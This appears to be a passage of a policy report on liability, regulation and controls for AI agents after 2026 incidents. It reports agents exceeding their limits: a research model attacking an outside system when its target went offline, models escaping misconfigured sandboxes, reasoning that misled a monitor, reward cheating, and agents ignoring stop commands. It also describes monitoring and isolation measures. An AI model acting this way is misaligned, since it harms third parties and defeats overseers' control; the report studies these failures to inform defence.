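| Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | No |
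| Take on the provider's duties after certain changes (Article 25) | Whoever makes the change | No |

Article 4, the only duty on the list that already applies, has become weaker. It used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's new wording requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A deployer that ran a sensible course could probably show that it complied, even if an operator still believed that an instruction in the system prompt could block a deletion.

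Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act partly address Elish's concern that people are blamed for failures they had little control over. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the authority and support they need. A deployer could still appoint an overseer, complete the paperwork and leave that person to take the blame, so much will depend on whether regulators check how much time and control the overseer has.

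Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that buys a general office assistant and sets it to rank job applicants would be the provider of a recruitment system, with duties it may know nothing about.

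The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but the amended article requires it to help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. These obligations do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Gardhouse and colleagues note that draft guidelines from the European Commission are stricter about classification. Under them, a disclaimer in the terms of service will not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

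Routine configuration, such as an edit to the system prompt that the provider planned for, should not count as a substantial modification. It is less clear how to treat an agent that rewrites its own instructions or adds tools, because the Act is written for changes made by a person or company. The deployer seems the natural party to hold responsible for the change, because it let the agent edit itself, but a provider that shipped the agent with self-editing switched on would struggle to argue that it did not foresee the result.

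Most of the agents in the incidents described earlier would fall outside these duties even after 2027. The Act's high-risk uses do not include repairing software for a car-rental business or sorting a person's email.

### Who pays in Europe

Breaking the EU's AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act does not set out who compensates a victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does so for some losses. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. If a defect and another person's act together caused the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount, although it may be able to recover part of it from that person.

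That would help someone injured when an agent and its operator both made mistakes. It would not have helped PocketOS, because only individuals can claim and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as a missed sale.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that somebody's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such legislation after the year's incidents with agents. Those incidents also raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. For now, national negligence law will decide many of these cases.

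### California's AB 316 and the bills in Congress

In a Canadian case decided in 2024, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, takes a similar approach. Defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed somebody cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the company that trained the model as well as to the deployer.

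AB 316 rules out the defence that "the AI did it", but it does not make anyone automatically liable. A claimant still has to establish a legal wrong, and a defendant may still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was at fault. A developer sued by a customer could therefore still use Amazon's explanation, "user error". Removing only the AI defence may lead defendants to blame the person most closely involved instead.

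The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of 4 December 2026, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could keep or adopt stronger protections.

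Other proposals differ mainly in how they treat fault shared by several parties. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer might have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then try to recover the developer's share, but may get little if the developer has no money.

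The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state law that treats the developer as a manufacturer unless a third party has substantially altered the AI model. It would allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties and leave them to divide it among themselves. If a court assigned 70% of a $100,000 loss to a bankrupt deployer and 30% to the developer, the victim could collect all $100,000 from the developer instead of only $30,000.

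In a separate model law, the Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, and would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's costs. It argues that this gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The argument is persuasive for faults in the model but weaker for a deployer's stray password, because the developer cannot see it and the deployer could delete it in a minute.

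### Three invented cases

A payroll clerk at a hospital in California, angry about a missed promotion, asks the hospital's agent to email colleagues' medical leave records to a public mailing list. The clerk has no access to those records, but the agent does.

The clerk is to blame, and just culture offers no protection for a deliberate act of this kind. But the clerk probably cannot afford to compensate hundreds of colleagues, so they will claim against the hospital. Vicarious liability is uncertain when an employee acts out of spite. In Britain, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 staff, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta. A California court would apply its own test and might decide differently.

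The colleagues have a better argument that the hospital itself was negligent in letting any employee who could talk to the agent use the agent's wider access. Under AB 316, the hospital could not plead that the agent acted autonomously, but it could still blame the clerk. The developer's position is the least clear, because under the SAFE proposal a court would have to decide whether an action is "unintended" when the developer never wanted it but the person giving the instruction did.

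A company in Lyon uses an agent sold for recruitment. While testing it, a contractor sets a filter that rejects anyone with a career gap of more than six months, and forgets to remove it. Over three weeks in December 2026, the agent rejects 200 people, most of them women who had taken time off to raise children.

The contractor's lapse was an honest error, and the company deserves more of the blame if nobody was responsible for checking the settings before the agent went live. The AI Act's duties to monitor the system and appoint a competent overseer would apply only after 2 December 2027, when a regulator could fine the company for neglecting them. Changing a filter that the provider built into the product would probably not turn the company into a provider.

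The applicants can still rely on discrimination law, under which an employer can be liable for an unfair criterion without meaning to discriminate. The company would struggle to justify a filter that nobody wanted. Each applicant's compensation is harder to settle, because most of the 200 would not have got the job anyway. The company may be able to recover some of the money from the contractor, depending on their agreement.

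A new employee at a Californian travel firm is learning to use its booking agent. The practice and live versions have identical screens, and the employee mistakes the live version for the practice one. The employee tells the agent to cancel every booking for Saturday, and it cancels 140 real holidays.

The substitution test weighs against dismissing the trainee, especially if other trainees have mixed up the two screens before. The firm may still be inclined to do so because the trainee gave the order and is the nearest human. Whoever was at fault, the firm's contracts require it to give customers refunds or replacement holidays. California also generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, which limits how much of the cost the firm can pass to the trainee.

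The firm might try to recover its losses from the software supplier by arguing that identical screens make this mistake more likely. The supplier would answer that the firm chose to train people on a machine with live access, and the supplier's contract may cap its liability. AB 316 makes little difference here, because the agent did what it was told. The law has no settled standard for how far an agent should question a clear instruction from an authorised person, though it is fair to ask whether the model should have been designed to pause before cancelling 140 holidays.

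## Rules and practices that account for human influence

Evaluators test an agent with a particular prompt, set of tools and level of access. Once a company puts the agent to work, other people can change all of these. The case for assessing an agent together with the people around it has three steps:

1. People can change an agent's conduct after somebody has tested it.
2. A test of the agent alone therefore covers only part of the risk.
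3. The thing to assess is therefore the agent together with its people, access and settings.

There is good evidence that people can change an agent's behaviour after a test. Claude Code, for example, took far more unrequested actions when researchers removed one sentence about its authority from its prompt. A test that included the sentence would have been accurate for that prompt but badly misleading for a deployer who left it out.

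A deployer can narrow the gap between testing and actual use by keeping the prompt, permissions and model version unchanged after the test. A test of the agent alone is still incomplete, because the deployer cannot control what users will ask for or how carefully approvers will read.

The risks from an agent and from the staff around it often depend on each other, so a company can miss some of them if it tests the agent and manages its staff separately. For example, Anthropic's internal research model attacked a stranger's system after a timer had shut down its own target. A test with a working target would have missed this tendency, and a review of the staff would have found only the timer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and four other security agencies, similarly argues that risks often come from interactions between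 models, people, data and tools rather than from isolated flaws.

### Keeping the assessment finite

One objection is that such an assessment would never end. Ten settings with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and what people might believe or type adds more.

A tester can instead choose a stated set of foreseeable human errors and try each one. The incidents so far suggest at least six:

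- The prompt says there is no internet access, but the connection is open.
- A file within the agent's reach holds a credential for another system.
- A label describes a live database as a test copy.
- The task is impossible and the command for giving up does not work.
- The operator states a limit once, at the start of a long session.
- The approver accepts every request.

The tester runs the agent with none of these six errors, with each one alone and with each pair. This takes 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 conditions, compared with 64 for every possible combination. At 200 runs per condition, the total is 4,400 runs. Irregular already runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, so a developer could run this many. A small deployer might be able to test only the errors most likely in its own business.

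If an agent does no harm in 200 runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200, a standard approximation for 95% confidence), so the method would catch common failures but not those that occur once in 10,000 runs. It would also miss errors that nobody had listed, and before July 2026 few testers would have thought to include a false statement about internet access.

The Australian agency and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helps to find such errors in advance. Analysts start with the losses to avoid, map who controls what, and then ask how each control could cause harm. Somebody might fail to use it, use it when they should not, use it at the wrong time, or leave it in force too long. For example, an approver who controls deletions might fail to refuse a dangerous one,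 approve one on the wrong system, approve one before the backup has finished, or create a standing approval that nobody withdraws. Each of these errors can become a test case.

The Australian Signals Directorate also advises evaluators to vary an agent's autonomy, tools and access, but its evaluation advice does not include deliberately introducing operator errors. There is a strong argument that introducing them would help tests cover more kinds of failure, but it has not yet been shown that companies which test this way have fewer incidents.

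### Measures against insiders

Two-person review requires a colleague to approve any change to an agent's prompt or settings before it takes effect. xAI promised such a check after someone bypassed its existing review in 2025. Software has to enforce the rule, because if employees can skip it, it will mainly restrain the honest ones.

Reviewing changes to a prompt should be easier than approving an agent's individual actions, since the changes are less frequent and a reviewer can compare the old text with the new. But the check fails if the reviewer colludes with the person making the change or reports to them. An insider can also put a harmful instruction somewhere the review does not cover, such as the agent's memory or a shared document it reads. The Grok incidents support the case for review, but they do not show how many harmful edits a reviewer would catch.

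Separating duties means dividing a job so that nobody can carry out a harmful action alone. In an accounts department, one person might add suppliers and another release payments. The Australian agency and its partners apply this to agents, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that an agent that reads documents cannot also act on them. This limits the damage from one compromised agent but offers little protection against an administrator who configures all of them.

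The people who run an agent should also have separate duties, so that whoever writes its prompt does not also issue its credentials and control its logs. A company with one administrator cannot divide the work this way and may need an outside reviewer. The rationale for separating duties around agents, like that for two-person review, comes from ordinary security practice.

The joint guidance uses an example to show how several controls can work together. A company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT team asks it to install a security patch and, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and destroys the logs.

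The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests as a rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That would stop this employee, but not an administrator who is already allowed to delete logs. The Australian agency and its partners also recommend keeping agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. These controls work against the administrator too, provided someone else does the review.

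Recording who gave each instruction makes it harder for people to conceal their role in what a shared agent does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking specific users to agents to keep the agents' actions accountable. For example, the harness could request a credential identifying both the agent and the employee, and the database could record both names.

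Some actions can't be attributed to a single person. An agent may start on a schedule, pass its work to another agent or follow text that several people edited. If someone uses a stolen login, the log will show an innocent employee's name. Booth and colleagues consider it an open question how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. Naming people could deter misuse if employees know about it and expect somebody to read the logs, but this effect hasn't been measured either.

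### Measures against misconfiguration

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. It has the clearest rationale of these measures, as the PocketOS deletion illustrates, but it is less clear how well companies can apply it. Booth and colleagues ask how to set an agent's minimum access when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, and the experiment on permission policies suggests that people find such limits hard to write in advance.

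Access that was right at the start can also become excessive. In another example from the joint guidance, a company checks a procurement agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent was allowed to do both. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes to an agent system should trigger a review. This would help when someone changes the system, but not when an agent keeps access it no longer needs.

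Short-lived credentials limit how long someone who finds a credential can use it. Suppose an agent needs a production database for 15 minutes at a time, 240 times a year. A permanent key works for all 8,760 hours of the year. If the agent instead gets a new credential for each use, and each expires after 15 minutes, the credentials work for a total of 60 hours, a reduction of more than 99%.

The calculation assumes that the agent cannot obtain new credentials on demand. If it can, expiry protects against the misuse of stolen or forgotten credentials but not against the agent itself. Expiry also would not have helped the Supabase developer, whose agent emptied the database during its assigned task. Expiry does reduce the risk from forgotten credentials, because they stop working, but the calculation measures exposure, not the number of incidents prevented.

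A credential can also have limits that match the job. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises particular employee records and a maximum total payment, and hardware blocks any action outside those limits. If the director sets the maximum too high, the hardware will enforce the wrong figure. The case study does not report how many errors or attacks this design stopped.

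Checking that a test environment is isolated requires trying to break out of it. Irregular's customers wrongly believed that their tests were offline, so a document confirming this would have repeated the mistake. Anthropic now wants its outside test partners to verify isolation before every evaluation by having the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. They should instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. The trial should take place without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. For ordinary deployments, IMDA's advice on OpenClaw includes the simpler step of attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work.

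Some evidence suggests that looking for faults finds them. Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these led to an outside system being compromised. A search that finds nothing is less informative, because somebody may change a setting afterwards, or a stronger model may find a route that a weaker one missed. A search can also miss flaws that nobody knows about, such as those that let OpenAI's models get out of their test environment.

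### Measures against misunderstanding

A written scope specifies which systems an agent may use and what it may do to them. Anthropic now asks test partners to include one in every prompt and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to conclude that real websites belong to a simulation.

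Stating the scope has experimental support, since coding agents took fewer unrequested actions when the prompt said what they had authority to do. The rationale for using instructions instead of claims is persuasive, but Anthropic's announcement does not compare the two wordings. Even a clear scope can lose its effect over time. A reminder stopped Mythos 5 much less often after the model had worked for a few more turns.

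To make approvals more useful, IMDA suggests reserving them for significant steps, such as payments and permanent deletions. Requests should briefly explain the risk rather than give the approver long logs to decipher. For the riskiest actions, the approver may have to write a justification. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. This prevents an agent from treating silence as consent, although an engineer whose overnight job keeps stopping may switch the approvals off.

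IMDA also recommends checking the approvers, partly by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's proposals. A low rate is weak evidence that they are approving without reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect approver who handles 500 requests has a 61% chance of never seeing a dangerous one (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), and would then have the same record as someone who approved everything without reading it.

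IMDA also suggests tracking response times, which are more useful to a manager. Nobody can assess a complicated command in half a second, though a slow response may only mean that the approver was away. The most direct check is to plant a fake dangerous request and see whether the approver refuses it. Anthropic did this in its experiment on approvals, and most testers approved the command. This is good evidence that ordinary approvals let many dangerous commands through, but it does not show how much IMDA's changes would help.

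Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. In Tencent's example, CodeBuddy explains that a command will make a compressed copy of a database without changing the original. This should help people who cannot read the command themselves. However, if the model that wrote the command also writes the explanation, the same mistake may appear in both. IMDA's case study does not report whether users catch dangerous commands more often with these explanations.

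How long an approval lasts in CodeBuddy also depends on the action. Permission to edit files ends with the session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. An approval given by a tired user can therefore last longest for the type of action that can do the most damage. Tencent partly addresses this with a monitor that can require fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if it matches a pattern the user has already approved.

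Training should correct people's false beliefs about agents before those beliefs cause harm. IMDA wants the people who oversee agents to learn how agents commonly fail, such as by relying on an outdated policy, and to have enough expertise to judge the agents' work. X0PA, a recruitment software company, trains its users to watch for agents that misread unusual careers. Neither IMDA nor X0PA gives figures on whether trained people catch more errors. HSE's advice on slips implies that training will not stop people from clicking the wrong button.

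Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a misunderstanding without requiring anyone to notice it first. Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act after the user confirms, with later audits of a sample |
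| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem, then act if an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing |

The division focuses engineers' attention on actions where errors would be hardest to undo. But Dayos questionably treats access requests as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but that person may already have read salary records. Reversibility protects much better against deletion than against disclosure. In one clear example of its benefit, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have let PocketOS recover its database. Dayos does not report how many errors it has reversed.

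### What official frameworks say about people

Singapore announced IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. It emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable, according to the digital ministry's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA updated the framework in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies. GovTech, the government's technology agency, has a separate framework for identifying agents' risks and matching them to technical controls. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes how it works. CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May.

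| Framework | What it says about people | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Gives duties to leaders, product teams, security teams and users; calls for training and audits of approvers | Its factors for rating risk cover the agent, its task and its access, but not the skill, workload or motives of its people |
| GovTech, described by Khoo and colleagues | Includes instructions, access controls and monitoring among the things to examine | Its three ways for a system to fail do not include an operator's error |
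| NIST draft by Booth and colleagues | Seeks to link agents' actions to the people who authorised them | Mostly asks questions; does not ask whether the authorising person understood the action |
| Joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate | Requires human approval for high-impact actions and clear responsibility for errors | Separates duties between agents but not between people; gives training a single line |

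GovTech's framework has no failure category for honest human mistakes, and this omission could change an organisation's conclusions. The framework describes each risk by where it arises, how the system fails and what harm results. The possible failures are that the agent performs badly, a malicious actor manipulates it from outside, or a tool or resource malfunctions. In Irregular's tests, the agent's instructions contained a false statement about internet access, but the person who wrote it was not malicious and no tool had malfunctioned. An analyst would probably have to record this as an agent failure and so might look for the remedy only in the model.

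A clear, harmful order from an insider does not fit well under "external manipulation". Khoo and colleagues expect organisations to keep updating their lists of risks, and adding "operator error" and "insider instruction" would be a small change. They recommend including only risks supported by research or real cases, and the 2026 incidents provide real cases of operator error.

NIST's draft is at an earlier stage. In it, NIST asks what information an agent's identity should include and how to withdraw its credentials, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later work. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received over 600 formal responses. If NIST goes ahead with the project, it intends to publish a practice guide with worked examples. Better identity records would help against insiders and shared accounts, but they would not have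 helped Crane, who knew whose token it was but misunderstood what it could do.

The frameworks also differ on how much companies should let agents do. The Australian agency and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while IMDA's framework includes examples from payroll, recruitment and private banking in which people or technical limits control the important steps. The stricter advice avoids more harm if companies follow it, but IMDA's is more useful to a company that has already decided to use an agent for sensitive work.

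All four are voluntary and rely mainly on expert judgement about which controls work. Some of IMDA's companies report results, but these measure savings rather than safety. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in software costs, and Cyber Sierra says that its agent cut the time needed to complete a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. A large time saving may even put pressure on the reviewer to rush, since a careful check could use up much of it.

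### What Anthropic and Microsoft have proposed

Anthropic announced its new measures on 31 August 2026, after the break-ins during Irregular's tests and the incident in the British government's test. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own.

The main technical addition is a classifier that monitors internal security tests as they run. If a model tries to escape, probes its surroundings aggressively or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could prevent attacks from going unnoticed for six months again. The classifier's accuracy is uncertain, and Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled another of Anthropic's monitors.

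Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Besides isolation and a written scope, these include:

- keeping the keys for the model's own interface outside the test environment
- confirming that each challenge has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline
- monitoring the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and ending any run that leaves its scope

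If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner will try to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. These practices do not apply to ordinary customers, whose models have safeguards. Anthropic's announcement does not specify who will verify that partners comply, a notable omission because the original problem involved two companies with different expectations about procedures and safeguards.

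The announcement also describes a failure of human review at Anthropic. Automated monitors had flagged flawed training exercises, including some in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. The exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such exercises, and the model became more willing to attack simulated companies. This evidence that the exercises can do harm supports reviewing training exercises carefully, but Anthropic has not yet reported whether its stricter criteria reduce the number that pass review.

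Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing tasks. A model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail rather than break the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

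At PocketOS, an agent that reliably followed the rule about failing tasks would have stopped when its credential did not work. The emphasis on human control helps most when the person in control is well informed and acting in good faith. An agent that defers to whoever is giving instructions may be easier for an insider to misuse. A code for models therefore does not replace two-person review or limits on what each person can ask an agent to do.

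### Managing a model as an insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task.

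Many of these controls carry over from managing employees. A company does not give a new accountant every password just because the accountant seems honest, and the same caution makes sense for a model that has passed its tests. Limited access, separate duties, logs and a quick way to revoke credentials protect against an agent even when nobody knows whether it is misaligned, misdirected or mistaken. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that agents need controls at least as demanding as those for employees with privileged access. One reason is that an agent may take many authorised steps whose combined result nobody approved.

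The proposal also improves on AWS's reported practice of treating AI tools as extensions of the engineers who use them, with the same permissions. An engineer may need permission to delete an environment about twice a year, and an agent working for that engineer rarely needs it.

Insider-threat measures that focus on motive apply less well to AI agents. A manager can watch employees for signs of the pressures that NPSA found among insiders, such as debts, grievances and sudden changes in behaviour. A model has no debts, and although it may have learned harmful tendencies in training, an interview or a background check will not find them. Tests may not find them either, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian agency and its partners warn.

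Deterrence is weaker for AI agents than for employees. An employee who considers leaking customer data knows that it could lead to dismissal or prison. A company can withdraw a model, but it has little reason to expect that this prospect will affect the model's behaviour in the same way. Training is the nearest equivalent, and it has to work before the model has an opportunity to leak data. Punishment can still deter the employee who gives the agent its instructions, so a company that treats the agent as the insider must keep monitoring that employee too.

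Agents also work too fast for some of the methods companies use with staff. A manager may notice over several weeks that an employee is copying unusual files, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, argue more broadly that most current controls assume AI systems that run briefly, have a narrow purpose or keep a person involved. Controls on fast, irreversible actions have to block them before they happen.

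A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and they can share a weakness in a way that thousands of employees do not. The joint guidance suggests that several agents should approve actions of moderate risk, but this helps less if the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent will both miss only 1%, while two copies of a model that always miss the same actions will still miss 10%. Real copies would probably miss between 1% and 10%, so a different model or a person makes a better second reviewer.

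Because a model can be copied, a company can do something it can't do with a job applicant: test it in the same difficult situation 1,000 times, changing one instruction or permission each time.

Nadella's proposal rests on reasoning, and no results yet show that companies that manage models as insiders suffer less harm. However, the requirement that operators can stop a model mid-task is easy to test. An operator can give the agent a long, harmless job, send a stop command from a phone, and time how long the agent keeps working. Summer Yue did not discover that her stop messages didn't work until the agent was already deleting her email.
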